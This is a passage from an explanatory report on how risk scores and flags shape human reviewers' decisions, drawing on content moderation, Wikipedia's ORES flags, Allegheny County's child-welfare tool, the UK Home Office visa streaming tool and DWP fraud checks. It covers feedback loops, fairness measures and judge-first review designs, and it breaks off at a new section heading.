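Removing the flags is only one alternative, and a better display might help reviewers catch more harmful posts without opening more posts. In the previous section's example of sampling by score, 80 of the 100 unflagged harmful posts were among 1,000 that scored just below the threshold. If the platform lowered the threshold to flag those 1,000, reviewers would have 2,000 flagged posts, 380 of them harmful, and time to open only two thirds. If they opened the same share of the old and newly flagged posts, they would catch about 231 harmful posts, fewer than now.

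If the platform gave the extra 1,000 a second, paler colour, reviewers could open all the original flagged posts and then 350 of the new ones. At the present rates of judgement, they would catch about 292. The scores and the amount of reading are the same in all these cases, but the number caught ranges from 43 to 292.

Flagging posts by a score threshold makes it hard to separate model errors from display errors. A harmful post scored 0.49 goes unflagged partly because the model underestimated the harm and partly because someone set the threshold at 0.50. An audit that counts every unflagged harmful post as a model miss attributes the threshold's effect to the model.

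With the second colour as the display repair, the division of the 113 recoverable posts changes again:

| Order of repair | Recovered by the model | Recovered by better use of the same openings |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 77 | 36 |
| Display first | 68 | 45 |
| Average | 72.5 | 40.5 |

When reviewers can open only 1,350 posts, the model accounts for a larger share of the missed harm than reviewers' failure to open posts, whereas the reverse was true when reading was unlimited. A team with a fixed number of reviewers should use this version of the division, because it leaves out a repair that would require more reading than the team can do. With a perfect model, reviewers could open all 400 flagged posts and stay well within the limit.

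### Cause and responsibility

Knowing which repair would recover a missed post doesn't settle who should be held responsible for missing it. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes rules for assigning responsibility when a model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. It calls an error avoidable if a person working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise.

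Qi, Schölkopf and Jin tried the rules on chest X-rays, with a stronger model standing in for the doctor. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. In 83 of the inevitable cases, the weaker model had decided without referring the image to the stronger one. They still hold the AI and the designers of the referral rule responsible for those 83 errors, although a referral would not have prevented them. They reason that a responsible system should refer a case whenever a person might reduce the risk of error.

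That is a judgement about how designers should behave, so an auditor should report it separately from the number of errors a repair would prevent. In moderation too, a platform may be responsible for setting a threshold without testing it, even if a better threshold would have saved few posts.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides blame more finely and gives an example in which a clinician would receive 73.5% of the blame for an action instead of all of it. Both this percentage and the figure of 43.5 posts depend on assumptions about what everyone else would have done.

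### When the screen showed the wrong score

The worked example makes an assumption about how reviewers would respond to a different score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault often made the score on the screen wrong.

Workers at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, one model estimated each child's risk of being removed from home, and another estimated the risk of being reported again. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

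The fault made some database queries return zero instead of the correct value. This produced two scores for each case: the shown score, which the worker saw, and the assessed score, which the model gives with the correct inputs. Changes in the recorded roles of adults in a case also caused some of the differences. Comparing the two scores helps to separate the effect of the number on the screen from the effect of the underlying risk. With hypothetical investigation rates, the comparison works like this:

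| | Shown score 12 | Shown score 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed score 12 | 30% | 36% |
| Assessed score 18 | 54% | 60% |

The assessed risk is the same across each row and only the displayed number changes, so the 6-point difference measures the display's effect. Workers see the same number within each column but investigate the riskier cases 24 points more often, so they are using other evidence. This interpretation holds only if cases with the same assessed score are alike in other ways.

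In the real data, workers did not rely only on the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

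Workers also investigated cases that should have had the mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low. They investigated 66% of the cases that showed a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those in which the flag was wrong. Below the highest scores, there was no similarly clear sign that workers corrected scores that were too high.

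Among cases whose assessed score met the threshold for a mandatory flag, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool's launch to 71% after it, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers used the tool but could override its mistakes.

### How well the comparison separates the two

Most of the mistakes were small. The same three researchers reanalysed the fault in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). In their 10,946 cases, the shown score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and correct in 22%, but it was wrong by more than five points in only 10%. Small errors, such as a 13 shown instead of a 15, leave a worker little to correct.

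Small errors may matter even less in the middle of the scale. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores. If Allegheny's workers also disregarded these scores, the gap among cases shown as 11 to 15 would come from evidence the workers would have used anyway, without anyone noticing that the score was wrong.

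The fault also wasn't random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict its size from the features of a case. This is unsurprising, because replacing a value with zero changes nothing for a family whose correct value is already zero. Even among cases with the same assessed score, the odds of an investigation were 1.7 times as high when the shown score was too low. A low shown score is unlikely to have prompted more investigations, so the underestimated cases probably looked worse in ways that the assessed score didn't capture. The higher rate at which they were accepted for services also suggests this.

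Besides seeing the score, workers heard the allegation and could look up the correct family history in the county's records, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The comparison therefore shows that workers with full records and time to read them don't depend entirely on a score, but not how they would behave if the score were their main source of information.

In the 2022 data, the fault left the mandatory flag off 1,958 of the 2,849 cases that should have had it, while only 41 cases had a flag they should not have had. A rate of 57% among those 41 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it isn't clearly different from 66%.

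The later analysis also suggests that wrong flags had some influence. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for cases with a wrong flag and an overestimated score as for similar cases scored correctly, though the result (p = 0.02) did not meet the researchers' stricter significance threshold of 0.01. Investigations of wrongly flagged cases also seemed less likely to lead to services, which may be a sign of automation bias. The two papers' findings are compatible, because workers may have investigated wrongly flagged cases less often than correctly flagged ones but more often than they would have without the flag. Some workers may have investigated because they agreed with the flag, and others because they wanted to avoid asking a supervisor.

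A missing flag had a smaller apparent effect. Among underestimated cases with the same assessed score, all of which should have had a flag, the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower when the flag was missing. From the 77% investigation rate in the 2022 data, that is a drop of about 4 percentage points (range roughly 1 to 7). Because the fault wasn't random, this is only a rough estimate of the display's effect.

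Regression discontinuity is normally one way to check such an estimate. Fogliato and colleagues rejected it because many of the model's inputs take only a few values, so scores change in jumps and cases on either side of a threshold may differ in important ways.

A platform can repeat the Allegheny comparison after a scoring fault of its own if it has saved the score each reviewer saw and the inputs needed to recompute the correct one. It should not expect its reviewers to compensate as well as the call workers did, because those workers considered every case, whereas reviewers in the worked example never open 125 of the harmful posts. Suppose a similar fault pushed 50 of the flagged harmful posts below the threshold. Reviewers would normally catch about 41 of them. Without the flag they would open only two or three and catch 2, and better judgement would not help them catch the posts they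 never opened.

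## Checking whose items come under scrutiny

The counts so far combine everyone's posts. But a flag usually appears beside other cues, such as a username or account age, and reviewers relied on those cues before the flag existed. The same flag can therefore have different effects on two posts with the same score, depending on who wrote them.

Suppose a tool flags 100 posts from new accounts and 100 from established ones. The scores are equally accurate for both groups, and 30 posts in each are harmful. A "new user" badge makes flagged posts look more suspicious, so reviewers open 90 of the posts from new accounts but only 60 of those from established ones. In both groups, they act on 90% of the harmful posts they open and 10% of the harmless ones.

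| | New accounts | Established accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts | 100 | 100 |
| Opened | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful posts acted on | 24 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Harmless posts acted on | 6 of 70 | 4 of 70 |

In this case, the outcome is unfair even though the model is fair. A harmless flagged post has a 9% chance of a sanction if it comes from a new account and a 6% chance otherwise. Reviewers also miss 46% of the harmful posts from established accounts, compared with 19% of those from new ones.

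A biased model's flags can also make scrutiny more even. Suppose reviewers watch new users closely and rarely check anyone else. Even if the model is biased against new users, its flags could narrow the gap by also directing reviewers to harm in established users' posts.

### Two ways to measure equal treatment

The simpler measure is equal action rates, which means that reviewers act on the same share of each group's items:

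P(acted on, group A) = P(acted on, group B)

The other is equal rates of wrongful action, which compares only the harmless items:

P(acted on, given harmless, group A) = P(acted on, given harmless, group B)

TeBlunthuis and colleagues call the first "demographic parity" and the second "equality of opportunity".

Equal action rates and equal rates of wrongful action can conflict. Suppose 10% of posts from new accounts and 4% of posts from established accounts are harmful, and reviewers act on exactly those posts. The rate of wrongful action is then zero for both groups, but the action rates are 10% and 4%. To bring both action rates to 10%, reviewers would have to sanction 60 harmless posts in every 1,000 from established accounts. Unequal action rates are therefore a reason to investigate, but they don't prove unfairness.

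Measuring wrongful action requires many blind labels from people who also can't see the author. By the formula used for planning trials, detecting a difference between wrongful action rates of 9% and 6% takes about 1,200 harmless posts per group. If 30% of flagged posts are harmful, that means labelling about 1,700 flagged posts per group.

When reviewers sanction one group's harmless posts more often than another's, an auditor can find where the gap begins by comparing posts with the same score. Blind labels show whether the model's score means the same chance of harm for both groups. The log of openings shows whether reviewers open both groups' posts equally often. If they do, any remaining gap points to the reviewers' judgement.

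### Registered and unregistered editors on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's patrollers have long paid attention to who made an edit. One handbook advises them to "consider the source" when judging whether an edit is vandalism. The philosopher Paul de Laat objects that patrollers overuse such cues. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call the editors who attract this undue scrutiny "overprofiled".

They used their regression discontinuity to test whether flags reduce overprofiling, comparing the jump in reverts at each threshold between groups of editors.

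| Threshold | Editors | Reverted just below | Reverted just above | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% | 5.7 points |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% | 9.7 points |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% | 16.7 points |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% | 29.0 points |

Some of the paper's formulas have the two groups' labels switched, but its text and graphs agree on these directions.

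Without a flag, patrollers and other editors reverted unregistered editors' edits far more often than registered editors' edits with similar scores. The flag narrowed that gap from 8.9 points to 4.9 at the lowest threshold, and from 18.0 to 5.7 at the middle one. This is probably because patrollers were already checking unregistered editors, so flags on their edits added less new information.

Revert rates rose for both groups, and the gap narrowed because they rose faster for registered editors. Unregistered editors still had more of the added reverts because they made about 87% of the edits near the middle threshold. For every 100 edits just above that threshold, the flag added about 14 reverts of unregistered editors' work and 4 of registered editors' work.

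At the top threshold, the pattern reversed. The flag multiplied the odds of a revert by 1.43 to 1.62 for unregistered editors and by 1.11 to 1.49 for registered ones. Automatic reverts by bots may explain some of this difference.

### Editors without a user page

TeBlunthuis and colleagues repeated the comparison among registered editors, this time between those with and without a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. Most committed editors create one early, so not having one suggests that an editor is new. At the lowest threshold, the flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without a user page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. In this comparison, the flag widened the gap between the two groups from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

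Most of the rise among registered editors in the first comparison seems to have come from newcomers, whose flagged edits people reverted almost as often as those of unregistered editors (18.1% and 19.2%). The rate for established editors with a user page remained far lower than both. The gap between their rate and that of unregistered editors grew from 9.5 to 11.8 percentage points, although the ratio between the two rates fell. An auditor who compared only registered and unregistered editors would have reported a fairer system and missed the rise among newcomers.

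That matters to Wikipedia because newcomers are less likely to keep contributing after a revert, and well-meaning newcomers make many of the edits flagged at the lowest threshold. At the two higher thresholds, the study could not detect a difference between editors with and without a user page. Editors with one made only 1% of the edits near the middle threshold and 687 of about 394,000 near the top one.

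TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that patrollers may not have overprofiled editors without user pages in the first place. That would explain why the flag did not narrow this gap, but not why the gap widened. The flag may replace the IP address as a cue while reinforcing the red link that marks a missing user page. The study can't confirm this, because nobody assigned the cues at random and the groups may differ in other ways.

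The group results also don't fit the study's overall estimate. At the lowest threshold, the overall jump was 11.6 points, which is larger than the jump for either registered or unregistered editors, when an average should lie between the two. The researchers fitted each group separately, which may account for some of the mismatch, but the mismatch is another reason to doubt the exact size of the effect at that threshold.

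### A biased model behind a narrower gap

Treating items with the same score equally is fair only if the score means the same thing for everyone. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested this on hand-labelled edits by comparing the rate of damage the ORES models predicted for each type of editor with the true rate. The models were biased against editors without user pages and much more biased against unregistered editors.

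A given score therefore tended to overstate the damage in unregistered editors' work. Suppose that, among edits with the same score, 60% of registered editors' edits are damaging but only 50% of unregistered editors' edits are. If patrollers revert the same share of each group's edits, 55%, they wrongly revert at least 5 of every 100 edits by unregistered editors but may wrongly revert none by registered editors. On Wikipedia, unregistered editors still had the higher revert rate after the flag, at 50.2% against 44.5% for registered editors at the middle threshold.

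Volunteers labelled the training edits blind, so the bias more likely comes from the engineers' assumption that edits by established editors were sound.

Wikipedia's flags narrowed one gap even though the underlying model was biased against the group that gained in relative terms. An auditor who tested only the model would have predicted that the gap would widen.

### Reverts that other editors undo

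Nobody blind-labelled the reverted edits, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues used controversial reverts as a proxy for wrongful ones. They counted a revert as controversial if someone other than the original editor or the person who made the revert later undid it.

For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that someone undid fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the middle threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the top one. The fall at the middle threshold is borderline, because the interval for the change in odds excludes zero effect but the interval in percentage points runs from a rise of 0.27 to a fall of 0.55. The study found no clear change for unregistered editors at the lowest threshold, or for editors without a user page at any threshold.

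TeBlunthuis and colleagues take the falls as evidence that flags reduce wrongful reverts, while acknowledging that the substitute is imperfect. Its main weakness is that it looks only at edits that someone reverted. Combining it with the revert rates gives a different picture at the middle threshold:

| Per 1,000 edits by unregistered editors | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Reverted | 335 | 502 |
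| Share of reverts later undone | 3.08% | 2.81% |
| Reverts later undone | about 10.3 | about 14.1 |

With the flag, a smaller share of reverts were controversial, but more editors had a controversial revert. If the share of harmless edits is the same just above and just below the threshold, as the study's method assumes, then by this measure a harmless edit was more likely to be wrongly reverted with the flag than without it. At the top threshold, the same calculation gives about 24 undone reverts per 1,000 edits below and 23 above. This calculation uses the revert rate for all editors because unregistered editors made 94% of those edits.

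The table also implies that people undid only about 2.3% of the 167 extra reverts, if the flag did not affect the other 335. The extra reverts may have been mostly sound, or the flag may have made them look fairer by discouraging people from undoing them. Third parties could also see the flags on Recent Changes and on their watchlists, which show edits to pages they follow. Someone who might have restored an unflagged edit may leave a flagged one alone.

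A wrongful revert that nobody notices also counts as uncontroversial. This is more likely to happen to a newcomer editing a page that few people follow. Blind labels for a sample of reverted and unreverted edits would settle the question.

### Britain's colour-coded visa applications

From 2015, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used software called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk. An official then decided whether to grant the visa. David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined how officials used the colours. Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, gives these figures for visit visas decided in Croydon:

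| Rating | Daily target per official | Applications, January–February 2017 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 decisions | 13,560 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 35 decisions | 3,662 | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 decisions | 6,421 | 51.4% |

Officials refused red applications about 14 times as often as green ones, though the red applications may have been weaker. They still granted almost half of the red applications, so they didn't simply follow the tool. For settlement visas, they granted a larger share of red applications (72%) than of amber ones (62.5%).

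Bolt was concerned about confirmation bias, in which an official looks for evidence that supports the rating and gives too little weight to evidence against it. Managers told inspectors that the rating was only a guide, but appeared to use it to justify particular decisions when inspectors disputed them.

The colour also affected how much time and checking an application got. The targets gave an official three times as long for a red application as for a green one. Managers concentrated their checks on decisions that went against the rating, namely refused greens and granted reds. There were more than 3,600 of these in the two months and only five managers to check them. A wrongly granted green or a wrongly refused red was less likely to be checked.

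Inspectors also heard that someone had temporarily deleted a question from the tool by mistake, so some applications that would normally have been green came out amber. Comparing their refusal rate with that of similar applications from the weeks before and after would have given an estimate of the colour's effect.

In its published reply, the Home Office rejected the warning about confirmation bias. It said that officials assessed every application against the immigration rules, whatever its colour. It added that a new checking system, introduced in April 2017 after the inspection, included daily random checks that covered green applications officials had granted.

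Three years later, the inspector returned to the subject in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020). He was confident that officials did not refuse red applications automatically, and watched one official grant two of them. He was less sure that they assessed every green application individually, because officials in Croydon granted about 99.5% of them.

By then, an official needed a manager's approval to grant a red case, or to refuse a green one if no further checks or adverse information had come up. The accompanying guidance said that "Green cases should normally fall to be issued". Requiring approval catches careless overrides, but it also makes it easier to agree with the tool, and an official with 75 decisions to make in a day has little reason to seek permission to disagree.

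### The legal challenge

The later version of the tool added up scores for factors including the applicant's nationality, age, travel history and reason for travel. It also used the previous 12 months' records of immigration offences linked to similar groups of applicants.

In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a technology and rights campaign group, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reports that they alleged it discriminated by nationality and created a feedback loop. Nationalities were classed as suspect on the basis of past enforcement and visa statistics, and the extra scrutiny of those nationalities then produced more of the same statistics.

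The Home Office agreed to suspend the tool from 7 August 2020 while it redesigned the process. Its lawyers wrote that the suspension did not mean the home secretary accepted the allegations. No court ruled on the case, so the feedback loop remains an allegation, although the tool's inputs made such a loop possible.

### How a feedback loop forms

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications a year from each of two groups, and 5% of each group's applications break the rules. The agency has time to check 3,000 applications closely each year, and a close check always finds a violation if there is one. In the first year, it happens to check slightly more applications from group A.

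1. Officials check 1,600 applications from group A and 1,400 from group B.
2. They record 80 violations in group A and 70 in group B.
3. The tool counts recorded violations without considering how many checks produced them, so it gives group A a higher risk score.
4. Because of that score, the agency moves 300 checks from group B to group A the next year.

| Year | Checks, group A | Checks, group B | Violations recorded, group A | Violations recorded, group B |
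|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 1,900 | 1,100 | 95 | 55 |
| 3 | 2,200 | 800 | 110 | 40 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 500 | 125 | 25 |
| 5 | 2,800 | 200 | 140 | 10 |

By the fifth year, group A appears 14 times as risky as group B, although the two have been identical throughout.

The gap grows because the agency moves a fixed number of checks towards whichever group looks worse. If it instead divided the 3,000 checks in proportion to recorded violations, it would keep making 1,600 checks on one group and 1,400 on the other every year, and the original imbalance would neither grow nor shrink.

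This kind of loop occurs only if closer scrutiny produces more recorded violations, the tool learns from those records as if unchecked items were harmless, and its scores determine where the next checks go. In the example, dividing violations by checks would end the loop, since the result is 5% for both groups every year. That works only if officials choose applications at random within each group. If they check only the most suspicious ones, the groups' rates will depend on what share of each group's applications they check.

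### When the rating influences the decision

Visa officials decided every application, so the number of checks can't fully explain a loop in refusals. The tool can also create a loop by influencing officials' judgement. Suppose groups A and B each send 1,000 applications, 100 of which should be refused, and officials refuse all of those. The tool rates group A red, which leads officials to refuse 10% of its 900 sound applications as well. The refusal rate is then 19% for group A and 10% for group B, and a tool that learns from refusals will keep rating group A red. Dividing refusals by the number of decisions doesn't correct this, because 90 of group A's refusals are wrong.

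The effect of this loop therefore depends on which records the tool uses. A refused applicant can't travel on the visa and overstay it, so a tool that used only overstay records might count fewer offences by a nationality that officials refused more often. That would weaken or reverse the loop. The Home Office's internal guidance listed previous refusals and the share of visas granted among the "building blocks" of its system, alongside the offence records that fed the scores. The loop would be strongest if past refusals counted heavily.

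Content moderation can have both kinds of loop. If reviewers open more posts from new accounts, they will find more violations there. If a badge or flag also makes them judge those posts more harshly, some of those violations won't be real. A model trained on the resulting removals will learn both errors and give new accounts higher harm scores.

### When random checks stop a loop

Random checks can break a feedback loop because the tool's scores don't affect which items officials check. If the agency reserves 500 checks a year for randomly chosen applications from each group, officials will find 25 violations in each group on average. This shows that the groups are equally risky, however the agency distributes its other 2,000 checks.

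The agency should estimate each group's violation rate from the random checks alone, or weight every check by the inverse of its chance of selection. If it instead added 25 violations to each group's total in year five, the counts would rise from 140 and 10 to 165 and 35, and Group A would still appear almost five times as risky.

The checkers must also not see the classifier's harm score, or their results will include any errors that seeing it causes. Even then, the checks can't correct a rule that is itself unfair to one group, because every checker will apply it in the same way.

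Chance can restart a loop if the agency reacts to small differences. With 500 checks and a true rate of 5% in each group, the margin of error for each group's rate is about 1.9 percentage points. Officials could easily find 20 violations in one group and 30 in the other, and the agency shouldn't shift its checks in response to a difference that small.

The Home Office described its daily random checks as a way to assure the quality of decisions. Such checks could catch a visa that an official had wrongly granted to an applicant rated green. They would stop a feedback loop only if their results were also used to correct the ratings.

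### What replaced the streaming tool

The first replacement had no colours and ignored nationality. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes how staff checked each application against four criteria:

- The applicant had travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in one of a list of European countries, in the past five years.
- The trip would cost no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income.
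- The applicant or a financial sponsor had been in work for the past two years.
- The visit would last less than a month.

Applications that met at least three criteria were "non-complex" and went to a junior official, while the rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. Removing nationality doesn't make such a system neutral between nationalities. A £1,500 trip meets the second criterion only if the applicant earns at least £15,000 a year, which is far above typical incomes in many countries.

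Nationality became a factor again in October 2021, when a minister authorised closer examination of applicants from a list of countries. The next month, the Home Office automated part of the sorting. At the end of 2022, the system had 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to the complex route. One profile applied to everyone of a certain nationality who sought a six-month visa at a particular application centre. The Home Office justified this profile by citing the roughly 6% of matching applicants who had claimed asylum after receiving a visa.

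Neal, who had succeeded Bolt as chief inspector, found that officials generally decided applications on their merits and that the system appeared to comply with equality law. But applications labelled complex took longer, so the label meant a longer wait even for people who got their visas. The Home Office was also late in reviewing 10 of its 45 assessments of the profiles' effects on equality, nine of them by 17 to 65 weeks.

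The Home Office chose the nationalities using asylum claims and refusal rates under certain immigration rules. Closer examination can't create asylum claims, which only applicants can make, but it may well lead officials to refuse more applications. If it does, a nationality's place on the list will help produce the refusals that keep it there. Neal also found too little routine checking to show whether the sorting worked.

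## Changing the display and testing the change

The Home Office removed the colours from its tool but did too little routine checking to find out whether the new sorting worked. A team can avoid this problem by deciding, before it changes the display, which fault it wants to fix and how it will measure the result.

| Fault | How a team can recognise it | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical items get very different treatment | Openings or actions jump at a threshold | Graded marks or sorting | Less attention for items just above the old threshold |
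| Nobody sees harmful items with low scores | A blind audit finds harm among unopened items | Random unflagged items in the queue | Fewer flagged items opened |
| Reviewers copy the flag | They sanction the same harmless items more often with a flag | A judgement before the flag appears | Time |
| Scores are unreliable for some items | Blind labels contradict the scores in one language, format or group | No score for those items | Reviewers may take the gap as reassurance |
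| The model is wrong more widely | A blind audit finds poor precision or recall | A better model | Labelling and retraining |

### Smoothing the jump at a threshold

If posts scored 0.49 and 0.51 get very different treatment, the tool can sort items by score or shade them by score, starting very pale at the threshold. In the small laboratory experiments with coloured dots, people spotted targets more reliably with graded marks than with a single mark.

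Neither remedy gives reviewers more time. With shading, they will probably open fewer posts just above the old threshold and miss some harm there that they now catch. If posts are sorted instead, the score at which reviewers stop depends on their workload.

A team can check the result by repeating the regression discontinuity at the old threshold. If the jump remains after the colour is removed, something else, such as a filter or a bot, still takes effect at that score.

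### Reserving places for random posts

Shading posts by harm score does not help reviewers find a harmful post that the classifier scored 0.05. To find such posts, the tool can reserve part of reviewers' time for randomly chosen unflagged posts.

In the worked example, reviewers open 900 flagged posts and 450 unflagged ones. Suppose the platform has them skip 100 of the flagged posts and open 100 more unflagged posts, chosen at random. If reviewers open flagged posts in no particular order, 30 of the 100 they skip would be harmful, and they would have caught 27 of those. About one of the 100 extra unflagged posts would be harmful, and reviewers would have an 80% chance of recognising it. The platform would therefore lose about 27 catches and gain about one. Reviewers would also sanction about three fewer harmless posts, because they are harsher on flagged ones.

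The loss is smaller if the platform gives up only the lowest-scoring flagged posts. Suppose, as in the queue example, that the 1,000 flagged posts have calibrated scores spread evenly from 0.50 down to 0.10. If reviewers work from the top and open 900, the last 100 they open score between 0.18 and 0.14, and about 16 of those are harmful.

| Flagged openings replaced | Harmful posts among them | Catches given up | Catches gained |
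|---|---|---|---|
| Any 100 of 900, in no order | 30 | 27 | about 1 |
| Lowest-scoring 100 of 900 | 16 | 14 | about 1 |
| Lowest-scoring 100 of 500, on a short-staffed day | 32 | 29 | about 1 |

Reviewers lose twice as many catches on the short-staffed day because they stop at a higher score, so the posts they give up are more likely to be harmful. If they reserved one flagged opening in nine instead of a fixed 100, they would lose about 16 catches that day.

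Sorting flagged posts by score can free openings for the random places. Reviewers who open the top 800 in score order catch about 245 harmful posts, slightly more than the 243 they catch now by opening 900 in no particular order, which leaves 100 openings to reassign. The platform could also start with the 450 openings that already go to unflagged posts, and reassign openings from flagged posts only if it needs more evidence.

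One day's sample of 100 random unflagged posts gives little evidence, because about a third of the time it will include no harmful ones. After 30 days, the platform would have 3,000 posts, about 33 of them harmful, and could estimate that its model misses about 100 harmful posts a day, plus or minus 34. Separate labellers should judge these posts blind, because ordinary reviewers would act on about four harmless posts for every harmful one.

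The tool can show posts one at a time and unmarked, to keep reviewers from recognising the random ones.

### Unmarked random cases in a benefits office

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already works this way. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can request an advance before their first payment. A model scores each request for fraud risk, and a caseworker reviews those with high scores. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, DWP mixes in requests from a random control group. Caseworkers see no risk rating and don't know that the model generated a referral.

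Because caseworkers judge both kinds of request without seeing a score, the score can't bias the comparison between them. In 2024–25, DWP found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud as random sampling. The record includes no comparison between caseworkers who see the score and those who don't, so it can't show that hiding the score improves decisions.

The checks also affect honest claimants. DWP pauses payment until a caseworker has dealt with the referral, and the claimant has to supply more evidence, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The median delay was one day for high-risk requests that caseworkers then approved. A random control group puts a similar burden on people nobody had reason to suspect.

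A control group can show that a model beats chance without measuring how much fraud there is. The website Beyond the Vote (2026) quotes a DWP letter to Parliament saying that the department has no formal random enquiry programme for measuring the exact level of advances fraud. DWP estimates that fraud and error in 2024–25 came to between nothing and £60 million, out of £800 million in advances.

Reviewers also need to apply the same definition of harm to random and flagged items. DWP runs a separate programme that reviews existing Universal Credit claims, most of which it selects using rules about risk. In 2024–25, reviewers found errors in 20% of these claims, compared with 24% of a random sample that DWP tested for its annual statistics. The lower rate doesn't show that the rules work worse than random selection, because the random sample counted any error of 10p or more, while the reviews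 aimed to find larger ones. DWP is now testing a machine-learning model to choose claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. To judge that model fairly, DWP will need reviewers to check a random group of claims in the same way as those the model selects.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the flag

Some platforms will want reviewers to see the flag because it may help them. The tool can collect their judgement first, then show the flag and let them change their answer. Before the first judgement, it must also hide the flag in the list, or reviewers will already know about it when they open the post.

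Suppose the flag causes the entire difference between how reviewers judge flagged and unflagged posts in the worked example. Before seeing the flag, they would act on 216 of the 270 harmful flagged posts they open and 25 of the 630 harmless ones. After seeing it, they would act on 243 and 63. Showing the flag then adds 27 correct actions and 38 wrong ones. The platform could keep the first answers, which avoids the 38 wrong actions but loses the 27 correct ones, or send the 65 changed decisions to another reviewer who hasn't seen the flag.

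Saving a reviewer's answers from before and after they see the flag also makes it possible to measure copying. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice. For example, a reviewer who chose "remove" before seeing an orange flag may not have needed the flag to reach that decision.

There is some evidence that order matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), a consumer experiment, AI summaries affected people's ratings more when shown before user reviews than after them. Ratings have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the summaries misled anyone.

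Having reviewers judge an item before they see the AI's score doesn't remove the score's influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and gave a final answer. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, so an expert who first said 40% and then saw 60% would end near 50%. The AI influenced them more under time pressure, which most moderators also face. Moving halfway is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but not if it is much worse. Physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also made their own diagnosis first, and some still abandoned a correct one for a wrong AI suggestion.

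People can also stick to their first answer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Moderators who changed their decisions that rarely would gain little from correct flags.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*. They gave 70 doctors up to six difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group used the AI from the start, and the other wrote down their own assessments first.

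| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points against it). But the AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval from 1.1% to 16%). The doctors who judged first also gained from the AI, having averaged 75% before they saw it.

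These results give weak support for showing flags first in moderation. The AI working alone scored at least 87%, so doctors usually gained by following it, but in the worked example 70% of flags are wrong. Having reviewers judge each item before they see its flag makes more sense where they are better than the model at the final decision and the model is mainly used to choose what they read.

The 57-second difference was not statistically significant either, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't always followed the instructions. All six were in the group that judged first. A review tool can enforce the order by hiding the flag until it has saved the reviewer's first answer.

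If judging first slowed moderators by 9%, the same proportion as the 57 seconds, they would open about 1,240 posts in the time they now take to open 1,350, and catch about 20 fewer harmful ones. Asking for a first judgement on a random tenth of posts would reduce that loss and still measure copying, though it wouldn't prevent it on the rest.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow what the doctor had written. A platform that uses a language model should therefore save the model's score before the reviewer answers.

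### Withholding unreliable scores

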